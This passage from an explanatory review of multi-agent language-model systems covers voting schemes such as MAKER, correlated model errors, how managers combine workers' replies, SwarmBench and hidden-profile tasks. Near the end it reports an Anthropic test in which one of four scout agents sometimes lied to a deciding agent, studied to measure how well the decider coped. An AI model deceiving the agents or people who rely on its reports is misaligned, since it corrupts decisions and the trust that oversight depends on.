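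If the final answer depends more on the sub-answers when contexts are separate, as the third column suggests, a wrong sub-answer also does more damage, so separate contexts make checking both more informative and more necessary. The experiment covered a single model from 2023, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues could not directly observe the reasoning that produced an answer.

### Errors in long chains

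Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a task has many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that nobody corrects them and that one error ruins the result.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a way to make such chains reliable. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

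MAKER assigns each move in a million-step task to a separate agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The next agent starts from that position, without the full history of the task.

In the main run, the system also rejected any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked for a new one. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in 10 answers longer than about 700 tokens. One long answer repeated doubts about the rules and how to read the position until it reached the token limit. The system rejected badly formatted answers instead of repairing them because a formatting mistake was often a sign of a reasoning mistake.

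Finally, several agents attempt the same move, and the system keeps collecting answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If k is 3, a vote of 3 to 0 or 4 to 1 is enough, but 3 to 1 is not.

### How voting reduces errors

The effect of k follows from a short argument. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the correct answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k correct votes. Any particular sequence of those votes has probability

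pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ.

Now reverse every vote in the sequence, so that each correct vote becomes wrong and each wrong vote becomes correct. The wrong answer then wins, and the probability of that sequence is

pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ.

The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its reverse, whatever w is. Every sequence in which the correct answer wins has exactly one reverse, so the overall odds of a correct decision are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. As a probability, this is

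1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

To find the chance that all s steps are right, raise this to the power s. With p = 0.99, the odds at each step are 99ᵏ to 1, which gives the following results for a million steps:

| Lead required, k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that a million steps are all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | almost 0 | 2.0 |
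| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k, the required lead in votes, from 3 to 4 increases the cost by about a third and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

Voting becomes far more expensive if each agent handles many moves. A sample of 1,000 moves usually contains an error, and samples with errors rarely match, so reaching agreement takes many samples. At a per-move accuracy of p = 0.99, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that giving each agent 1,000 moves instead of one would make the task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

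In the actual run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3. If its error rate was exactly 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a 35% chance of success with k = 2 and a 99.9% chance with k = 3. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### What MAKER assumes

The result depends on someone already knowing how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent a correct strategy, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. A short computer program can follow the same strategy. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan, which they distinguish from the ability to devise one.

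In a preliminary experiment, agents also proposed and voted on ways to divide a multiplication problem. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This shows that agents can sometimes vote on the plan as well as the steps, although multiplication, unlike most research questions, can be divided in well-known ways.

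Voting also requires that the correct answer be more likely than any wrong one at every step. It accepts the agents' most common answer without establishing that the answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes MAKER's votes, which add redundancy, from sound local certification, in which a check never approves a wrong answer. Lean's proof checks are close to this ideal. A program could also check whether a move in the Towers of Hanoi follows the rules, but the experiment relied on votes.

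The most important assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose that on one of the million steps, the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. With k = 3, voting produces the correct answer to this step 23% of the time. With k = 4, this falls to 16%, because the extra votes favour the more common answer. Accuracy on the other 999,999 steps can't make up for an error on this one.

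MAKER had a milder version of this problem. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other step. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in two of the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. If they had described it the same way, their votes would have gone to a single wrong answer. The correct answer still won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

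Discarding suspect answers helped mainly by reducing such shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting.

### Models often make the same mistakes

Different models also tend to make the same errors, which limits how much it helps to ask several of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

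Models from the same company tended to share more of their mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak models in a vote with stronger ones therefore reduces the number of errors but can make the remaining errors harder to outvote.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a judge that could recognise the correct answer would have gained 14 percentage points over the vote.

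Correlated errors can reduce the benefit of voting without eliminating it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to decide how questions on betting markets had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent. The measured correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69, and the actual gain was smaller than independence would predict.

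Adding voters doesn't solve the problem, because workers can fail together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers whose errors are usually independent, but who all become less reliable during an occasional shared failure. Suppose each worker is wrong 10% of the time on ordinary questions and 60% of the time during a shared failure, which affects 5% of questions. Each worker is then wrong on 12.5% of questions overall. If those errors were independent, a majority of nine would be wrong about 0.25% of the time. With the shared failure, the majority is wrong about 3.8% of the time, and nearly all of those errors come from the 5% of questions it affects.

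*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates that voting among an unlimited number of agents would reduce a 20% error rate to between 4% and 18%, which is 21% to 90% of a single agent's error. The calculation assumes that each agent is right 80% of the time and that error correlations fall in the range measured between different families of open models.

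MAKER's steps were much simpler than these questions. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same model twice on 10,000 steps, no step had an error in both runs. Treating errors as independent was therefore a good approximation for most of that puzzle, but the other studies give strong reasons not to do so for open-ended questions.

### How many errors does a manager need to catch?

Many systems have no vote. Each worker handles a different piece, and the manager has to notice any mistakes. Let e be a worker's error rate, n the number of workers and d the share of errors that the manager catches and repairs. If errors are independent and a single remaining error spoils the answer, the chance of failure is

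1 − (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

If five workers are each wrong 10% of the time, an unchecked answer fails 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If the manager catches three quarters of the errors, each worker's effective error rate falls to 2.5%, and the answer fails 12% of the time.

| Share of errors caught | Failure rate with 5 workers | Failure rate with 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 23% | 64% |
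| 75% | 12% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% |

A manager that catches 75% of errors makes a team of 20 about as reliable as an unchecked team of five. Larger teams therefore need checks that catch a larger share of errors, as well as more checks.

The calculation assumes that every repair succeeds. Suppose the manager sends each rejected answer back to a worker, which is again wrong 10% of the time, and repeats the check until an answer passes. The failure rate for five workers then rises only from 12% to 13% if the attempts are independent. But a worker that misinterprets its instructions will probably do so again, so the real increase could be much larger.

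Some errors never reach the manager. *MASIF* (2026) traced local errors in runs of multi-agent systems and found that the agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. The 10% in the example should therefore be the error rate of the workers' final answers.

The share of wrong answers that a manager catches depends on the sub-question and on the manager. A manager can catch every wrong pair of factors with one multiplication, but a wrong count of complaints looks as plausible as the right one. A manager may also miss errors that it would make itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It also marked correct answers as wrong when it could not answer the question correctly itself. A manager built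 on the same model as its workers may therefore be least reliable at spotting its workers' errors.

### How much did checking help on hard mathematics?

A result from December 2026 suggests that a well-organised team of agents can solve many more problems than independent agents, although it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from checking. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues tested three arrangements of agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. All three used the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system that worked in organised phases solved 18 (78%).

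Lattimer and colleagues observed that agents working together tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early. Their phased system explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. The increase from 57% to 78% therefore reflects at least two changes, a wider search and more checking. Checking can reject a wrong answer and prompt another attempt, but it can't select a correct answer that no agent has found. To separate the effects, one could run the same search without the checks and count the problems on which some agent found the correct answer. The difference between that count and the number solved would show how much a better judge could add. With only 23 problems, each is worth more than four percentage points, so even a careful comparison would leave considerable uncertainty.

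*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. Repeated attempts and a reliable check were therefore enough for the nine solved problems, and the more elaborate design mainly saved money. This may not be true of Lattimer and colleagues' prover, because a team of agents can approve a wrong answer, whereas Lean does not approve an invalid proof.

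### Correct answers to the wrong sub-questions

Even perfect checks on each piece can miss a mistake in the plan. In the second-smallest-number example, the replies 23, 29 and 50 would all pass a local check, but the correct answer, 12, is not among them.

In Ought's experiment, some participants checked for this kind of gap by judging whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. They often missed it. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. In a closer analysis, Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in 8 of the 9 false claims they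 accepted.

In formal mathematics, Lean checks both the lemmas and whether they prove the theorem, so a poor division of the work leads to an unfinished proof rather than a false one. But an agent may fail to prove a lemma because it needs help, because the lemma is false, or because the plan that produced the lemma is flawed. A system that always responds by splitting the lemma again can use its whole budget on a bad plan. In *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026), agents report why they failed, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof can correct a lemma or replace a branch of the plan. With Claude Opus 5, the system proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while the same model proved 19 in its usual programming tool. The comparison covers the whole design, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising the plan.

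Lean can't check whether a formal theorem expresses the question a mathematician meant to ask. If the translation into Lean leaves out a condition, Lean can accept a correct proof of a different theorem. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) tested this kind of translation on problems from theoretical computer science. Its system produced a faithful formal version in about 57% to 62% of cases, depending on the model, and did better than general programming agents.

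Most tasks have nothing like Lean's final check. Suppose a company asks whether to open a shop on a particular street, and the planner sends workers to study rents, local incomes and competitors. A judge could confirm every figure in their reports without noticing that the street will close for two years of construction. To find that gap, someone has to compare the list of sub-questions with the original question and ask what else could change the answer. This check can't be done one sub-question at a time, and it may require as much knowledge of the subject as planning did.

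## How does the manager combine the workers' answers, and where does it fail?

Even if the planner asks the right sub-questions and every worker answers correctly, the manager still has to combine the answers. If the task calls for a sum, the manager can just add the replies. But most replies are prose, so the manager is usually a language model that reads them and writes something new. The compute this step takes and the information it can lose depend on how much the manager reads at once and how many times a model rewrites the material.

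### Four ways to combine results

Suppose 200 workers each read one part of an archive and write 300 tokens about it. The replies total 60,000 tokens, but the manager's model can hold only 8,000.

A program could join the replies end to end. This takes almost no computation and keeps everything the workers wrote, so it suits translated chapters or a set of downloaded files. But repetitions and contradictions remain, and the result has no overall conclusion.

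If a single merging prompt contains all the replies, the manager can compare any two of them, but here the replies don't fit in the model's context window. A model with a larger window could hold them, though a long input also makes errors more likely.

The system can get around the limit by merging replies in a tree, as Wu and colleagues did with book summaries. It sorts the replies into ten groups of 20, and a model reduces each group from 6,000 tokens to 300. The manager then reads the ten results, 3,000 tokens in total. This takes 11 merging calls instead of one, and if replies in different groups contradict each other, the contradiction may be lost before any model sees both sides.

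The workers can also pass on a running summary. Each one reads its own part and the summary so far, then writes a new summary for the next worker. The manager reads only the last summary.

| Method | Merging calls | Can all the workers run at once? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining end to end | 0 | Yes | Contradictions remain |
| One merging prompt | 1 | Yes | The replies may not fit |
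| Merging in a tree | 11 | Yes | Each merge discards detail |
| Running summary | 1 | No | Early facts must survive many rewrites |

If each worker takes five seconds, the running summary takes about 17 minutes to reach the manager, while parallel workers finish in five seconds if there are enough machines. A fact from the first part must also survive 199 rewrites. If each rewrite kept it 99% of the time, it would reach the manager only 14% of the time. At the same rate, it would survive the tree's two merges 98% of the time, though a merge that combines 20 replies into one probably loses more than a single rewrite.

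### Passing a summary along a chain

A running summary lets later workers know what earlier workers found, which is a large advantage. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built *Chain of Agents* around this idea. Zhang and Sun (2025) explain it in a blog post of the same name, using the question "Who is the grandchild of A?" and a text split into four chunks.

| Chunk | Relevant fact | What the worker passes on |
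|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's spouse is D | A's spouse is D |
| 2 | A's child is B | A's child is B |
| 3 | None | A's child is B |
| 4 | B's child is C | A's child is B and B's child is C, so A's grandchild is C |

If the four workers had read their chunks independently, worker 4 would have had no reason to mention C, because its chunk mentions B but not A, and the question is about A. As with the median, a manager can solve this in rounds, first asking every worker who A's child is, then asking every worker who B's child is. That takes eight worker calls instead of four, but the workers in each round can run in parallel.

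The chain works here because the facts come in a convenient order. If chunk 4 had come first, its worker would have had to pass on a fact about B before there was any sign that B mattered. Zhang and colleagues ran the chain from the end of the text to the beginning, and the score on MuSiQue, whose questions each need several linked facts, fell from 37.1 to 29.8. On the simpler HotpotQA, a random order scored slightly higher than the natural one.

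They also compared the chain with two systems of independent workers. In one, the workers voted on the answer, and in the other, a manager merged their replies. All the systems used a PaLM 2 model from Google that could hold 8,000 tokens. The single model read only as much of the text as fit within that limit.

| Test | Single model, text cut off | Workers vote | Manager merges replies | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
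| HotpotQA, linked facts | 45.6 | 43.0 | 50.6 | 53.6 |
| MuSiQue, harder linked facts | 26.9 | 26.7 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| NarrativeQA, books and film scripts | 12.0 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 25.3 |
| GovReport, report summaries | 20.6 | 25.4 | 16.5 | 26.1 |
| RepoBench-P, code completion | 56.3 | 33.7 | 28.0 | 58.3 |

The chain did best on all eight tests in this comparison, including the three not shown. Most of the chains were short, however. A HotpotQA question needed between two and three workers on average, while NarrativeQA needed about 12. On NarrativeQA, Claude 3 Opus scored 24.0 as a chain with a much smaller window, and 6.6 when it read up to 200,000 tokens directly. These results date from early 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current models handle long texts.

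When the last worker answered the question itself, without a separate manager, the MuSiQue score fell to 26.8, about what the single model had scored. Giving the manager every worker's message instead of only the last one also lowered performance, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to conflicts between the messages. So a manager can do worse with more information if it has no good way to settle disagreements.

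To estimate how much information the chain lost, the researchers scored every message against the correct answer and checked whether any scored higher than the final answer. The average loss was between 0.9 and 3.9 points, depending on the test. This measure misses facts that no worker wrote down, so the real loss could be larger.

A chain can also fail completely if one worker writes "not mentioned" and each later worker repeats it, through to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. It may explain why two tests disagree so sharply. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which hid a fact in a long text, the chain raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 26.0% to 97.8%. When Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, ran the chain with Llama 3 70B on a similar task, it found the hidden item only 9.3% of the time. Almost every worker in such a task finds nothing relevant,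 so many of them could start a collapse. But Zhou and colleagues don't report the cause, and they were testing the chain as a rival to their own method.

### Structured replies and confidence scores

LLM×MapReduce uses independent workers and gives the manager more to work with. Each worker fills in four fields:

- the facts from its chunk that bear on the question
- the reasoning that leads from those facts to an answer
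- the answer, or "NO INFORMATION", which tells later stages to ignore the reply
- a confidence score out of 5

If the replies are too long for one prompt, the system merges them in a tree, and each merged reply has the same four fields. In the grandchild example, a worker that can't answer the question could still list "B's child is C" as a fact. But it would have to guess that the fact was relevant, and if it answers "NO INFORMATION", the system drops its facts.

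Confidence scores are useful only if the workers apply the same standard, so every worker sees the same scored examples. One example uses a text in which Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points because it is in the text, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5 because it is an inference, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0. Zhou and colleagues call this calibration. They tested the system without calibration, then without both calibration and the structured fields.

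| Version, with Llama 3 70B | English-language tasks | Code debugging | Finding numbers in long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| Without calibration | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| Without calibration or structured fields | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

On these tasks, calibration added between 1 and 5 points and the structured fields added between 12 and 34. The larger benefit therefore seems to come from giving the manager the facts and reasoning behind each answer. On simple retrieval, where a worker either finds the item or doesn't, all three versions scored at least 96. Across the whole InfiniteBench benchmark, the full system averaged 68.7 and the chain averaged 16.0.

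The facts that workers report matter more than the score. Suppose one worker reads in a contract that the notice period is 30 days, and another reads an amendment that changes it to 60. Each answer is fully supported by the chunk that worker read, so both deserve a 5. The manager can tell which one applies only if the second worker also reports that its page is an amendment and gives the date.

Many systems pass on much less. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews two methods that train an orchestrator to combine results. Both rely on language-model summaries, which the review calls "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the methods it covers has a manager that explicitly models how uncertain each worker's claim is.

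### What the manager can't recover

A manager that sees only summaries can't recover what the workers left out, like the missing 12 in the list of numbers. If a drug helped only patients under 60, but the worker that reads the trial report replies "the drug reduced symptoms", the manager can't tell whether the drug helped everyone. A better prompt can help the manager use the replies it has, as Xu and colleagues found, but it can't restore the missing age limit.

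Many systems show the manager only short replies. In the starting version of *MULTILOOP* (2026), a system for complex web research, the orchestrator receives only each subagent's final answer. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but a gap in an answer is easy to overlook. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) makes gaps more visible by returning each result with a summary, references to the evidence and a label that marks the subtask as resolved or unresolved. If time runs out, the result lists what is still missing.

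The manager can also search the workers' records. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran eight attempts at each question and compared several ways of combining them. One aggregator read only the final answers, and another read a summary of each attempt. A third read the final answers and could then search the full records by keyword and open the relevant steps. The table shows average scores on six tests and the extra cost relative to the cost of the eight attempts.

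| What the aggregator could read | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5 122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 3.7% |
| Summaries of the attempts | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 41% |
| Final answers and searchable records | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 5.7% |

Summaries took a lot of compute because a model had to read every record in full to write them. They helped somewhat on web searches with short answers but did badly on long reports. On difficult medical questions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 7.4 with summaries, 15.7 with final answers and 28.0 with searchable records. On such open-ended questions, the aggregator did better writing a new answer from several attempts than picking the best one, because the attempts had different strengths.

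The same experiments show that self-reported confidence can be unreliable. Choosing the most confident of MiniMax-M2.5's eight attempts raised its score on BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, from 50.2 to 70.7. On the medical questions, the same method scored 8.8, slightly below the 9.7 of a single attempt.

Lee and colleagues combined repeated attempts at the same question, so one attempt could fill a gap in another. When the workers divide the question, usually only one of them reads each piece, so access to that worker's record could matter even more. The manager could find the drug trial's age limit in the worker's full record, but only if the worker had opened the page that gives it. Otherwise, the manager would have to read the report itself or send another worker.

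A citation pass does a narrower job. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents return short pieces of evidence that the system can trace to the source documents, and an aggregator turns them into small reports. When a citation agent like the one in Anthropic's Research tool opens the drug trial to support "the drug reduced symptoms", it may notice the age limit and correct the sentence. But it starts from the claims in the report, so nothing prompts it to look for a serious side effect that the report never mentions.

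### SwarmBench

Researchers need to score planning, delegation and synthesis separately to find out which one models do worst. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *SwarmBench* with 400 problems, 50 in each of eight tasks, and chose each task to test one of the three skills.

The orchestrator is not allowed to use tools or answer the question by itself, and the system hides part of the material from it. It has to create workers, choose each worker's model from a pool of six mostly small or inexpensive ones, give the workers instructions and combine their results. These restrictions make it harder for a strong orchestrator to score well simply because it could answer the question alone.

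Two of the tasks are new. In batch download, the system must collect an average of about 11 files from simulated websites full of drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. In the treasure hunt, the orchestrator sends workers across a hidden nine-by-nine grid. Fast scouts find keys and open chests, and slower carriers bring back the chests, which count only once delivered.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators. The table shows three of them, along with Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone.

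| Task | Main skill | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Decomposition | 83.0 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Batch download | Decomposition | 87.8 | 61.5 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Questions about many documents | Decomposition | 48.8 | 46.9 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Reviews of scientific papers | Delegation | 77.2 | 81.4 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
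| Causes of software failures | Delegation | 10.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Treasure hunt | Delegation | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Long survey articles | Aggregation | 48.2 | 58.7 | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| Tables of facts from the web | Aggregation | 38.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | | 50.5 | 43.5 | 33.1 | 23.8 |

GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator on six of the eight tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 was the best on the other two, paper reviews and survey articles. The weakest of the ten orchestrators, Qwen3 30B, averaged 25.2, so the choice of orchestrator made a large difference even though all ten used the same pool of workers.

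These scores measure the final result. To assess the process, Gao and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and rate the orchestrator from 0 to 100 on decomposition, delegation and aggregation. For aggregation, the model checked whether the orchestrator waited for the relevant replies, compared them, used evidence to settle disagreements and changed course when the evidence contradicted its first guess. Aggregation scored lowest overall, with the largest drop for survey articles and tables of facts.

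Gao and colleagues checked the judge against a person who rated 50 runs of each task. The judge ranked runs in roughly the same order as the person did, with correlations of 0.79 for decomposition, 0.77 for delegation and 0.73 for aggregation. But the aggregation correlation would still be 0.73 if the judge scored every orchestrator ten points too low on that skill, and aggregation could then look like the weakest skill when it wasn't. Comparing the person's average scores for the three skills would help show whether aggregation is the weakest.

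Aggregation also comes last, so an orchestrator that delegated badly may have little worth combining. A cleaner test of aggregation would give every orchestrator the same worker replies and ask only for the final answer. Until someone runs that test, the low scores are moderate evidence that orchestrators are weak at aggregation.

The comparison with single agents is also limited, because the single agents were the six models from the worker pool and only one of them, Haiku 4.5, was also tested as an orchestrator. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 as an orchestrator but has no single-agent score to compare it with. Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, but it did worse as an orchestrator on batch download and on the causes of software failures. The difference on software failures is about half a problem out of 50 and means little. The gap on batch download is nearly six points, which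 is larger than the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 1.1).

Even the Haiku comparison isn't quite fair, because the orchestrator could hand work to five other models and spend more. Gao and colleagues also let a single Haiku agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as the team. The single agent's score on survey articles rose from 26.2 to 31.3, still well below the team's 40.5.

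### More workers don't save time in proportion

SwarmBench also measures how many workers run at once on average, and how much time this saves. It calculates the time saving by dividing the total duration of all model and tool calls by the actual duration of the run. Kimi K2.5 had the most workers running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number of workers.

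The manager's own work may be one reason that adding workers saves less and less time. Suppose four workers each take 5 minutes in parallel, and the manager then needs 10 minutes to combine their results. The run takes 15 minutes, compared with 30 if one worker did all the workers' tasks. If eight workers share the same work, they finish in 2.5 minutes, but the run still takes 12.5 minutes. Doubling the number of workers has shortened the run by only a sixth. In practice it may save less, because the manager has more replies to read.

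The measure can also make a wasteful team look efficient. If two workers do the same search at the same time, the total duration of the calls goes up but the run takes no longer, so the reported saving increases, even though a single agent would have searched only once.

### When only one agent has the decisive fact

Combining the workers' answers is hardest when most of the evidence points one way and a fact known to a single agent points the other. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group receives some shared facts that favour a wrong option and some facts that nobody else has. The right option becomes clear only when the members pool their facts. A meta-analysis that *Consilience* (2026) cites found that human groups doing these tasks spend much more time on shared facts than on unique ones, and are less likely to find the right option than groups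 in which everyone has all the facts.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported a version in which four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model in the test, gave the right option a majority about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If the four agents had voted by coin toss, the right option would have won a majority 31% of the time, so groups of most models did about as well as guessing.

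*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which is still accessible by road.

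Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises the shared facts after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
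| Agents share one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent must state all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents used the facts well once they had them, so most of the failure came from facts that nobody mentioned. The secretary could repeat only what the agents had shared, which is the same problem a manager has when it reads only summaries.

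This is partly good news for a system with a manager, because its workers don't have to reach agreement and so can't settle on an answer too early in a group discussion. A brief can also require every worker to report its facts, which is close to the condition that produced the best results. But the worker near the bridge may leave out the river level if the brief requires only a recommendation. In these tasks, all the facts were also true and short enough to share in full, so the results don't show whether a manager would accept one dissenting worker's report when the others might be right.

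In a case from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a radiology agent correctly reported that a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, while a cardiology agent and an internal medicine agent called them normal. The manager noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant. It still chose the wrong answer because two of the three agents supported it, and it didn't check the scan again. A single case can't show how often this happens.

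Counting answers makes even less sense when the workers have read different material, because one worker that finds a penalty clause outweighs any number that found none in their own pages. When all the agents have answered the same question, *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) describes a test of whether the manager is relying on how many agents gave each answer. The system presents the manager's chosen answer as the minority view and asks again. Managers changed their answers more often when their first choice had been wrong.

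Always siding with the dissenter would be no better, because the dissenter is sometimes wrong. Anthropic also tested this, in a setting much like a manager's. One agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent about this. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

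The agent could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted an honest one. When each worker reads a separate chunk, their reports don't overlap. A planner can create overlap by giving the most important pages to two workers. Otherwise, when a single reply would change the answer, the manager has to open the source or have another worker read it.

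## When does splitting a long text beat reading it whole?

An agent that reads a whole text avoids the losses caused by splitting it and by using a manager, but it tends to make more mistakes as the text gets longer. Xu and colleagues' framework for comparing the two approaches attributes a divided system's final score to losses from the split, the manager and the workers.

### Three losses

Suppose that a perfect answer scores 1 and that each worker may send 100 tokens. The best available manager scores 0.95 when it receives the best replies that fit in 100 tokens. The 5% loss comes from dividing the text, since neither the workers nor the manager have made a mistake. The system's actual manager scores 0.855 with the same replies, or 90% of 0.95. It scores 0.684 with the replies the workers actually write, or 80% of 0.855.

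| Manager and replies | Score | Ratio to the score above | Loss, −ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answer | 1 | | |
| Best manager, best possible replies | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Actual manager, best possible replies | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Actual manager, actual replies | 0.684 | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The final score is the product of the three ratios, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684. If each loss is defined as −ln(ratio), the three losses add up to about 0.38, and e^(−0.38) is again 0.684. Adding losses is convenient for long texts because, if each extra chunk multiplies the score by the same factor, it adds the same amount to the total loss.

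Xu and colleagues could not measure the three ratios directly, because nobody has perfect replies or a perfect manager to test. Instead, they varied the chunk length and compared the results with those of a single model. The ratios also depend on one another. A manager that always chose option A would make its workers' errors look harmless, because it would score the same with good replies as with bad ones. A better prompt from the planner can also reduce more than one loss, because it may improve both the workers' replies and how the manager combines them.

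### The length at which splitting wins

Under two assumptions, the framework implies that the divided system always does better than the single model beyond some text length, even if its models are weaker. The first assumption is that the single model's loss grows faster than the length of the text, so that its loss per token rises without limit. The second is that the divided system uses chunks of a fixed length and that each chunk adds at most a fixed amount of loss, including its share of the manager's errors.

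The proof compares the loss per token. A text twice as long has twice as many chunks, so the divided system's loss per token never exceeds some constant. The single model's loss per token eventually passes that constant and stays above it, so the single model has the higher loss on all texts beyond that length.

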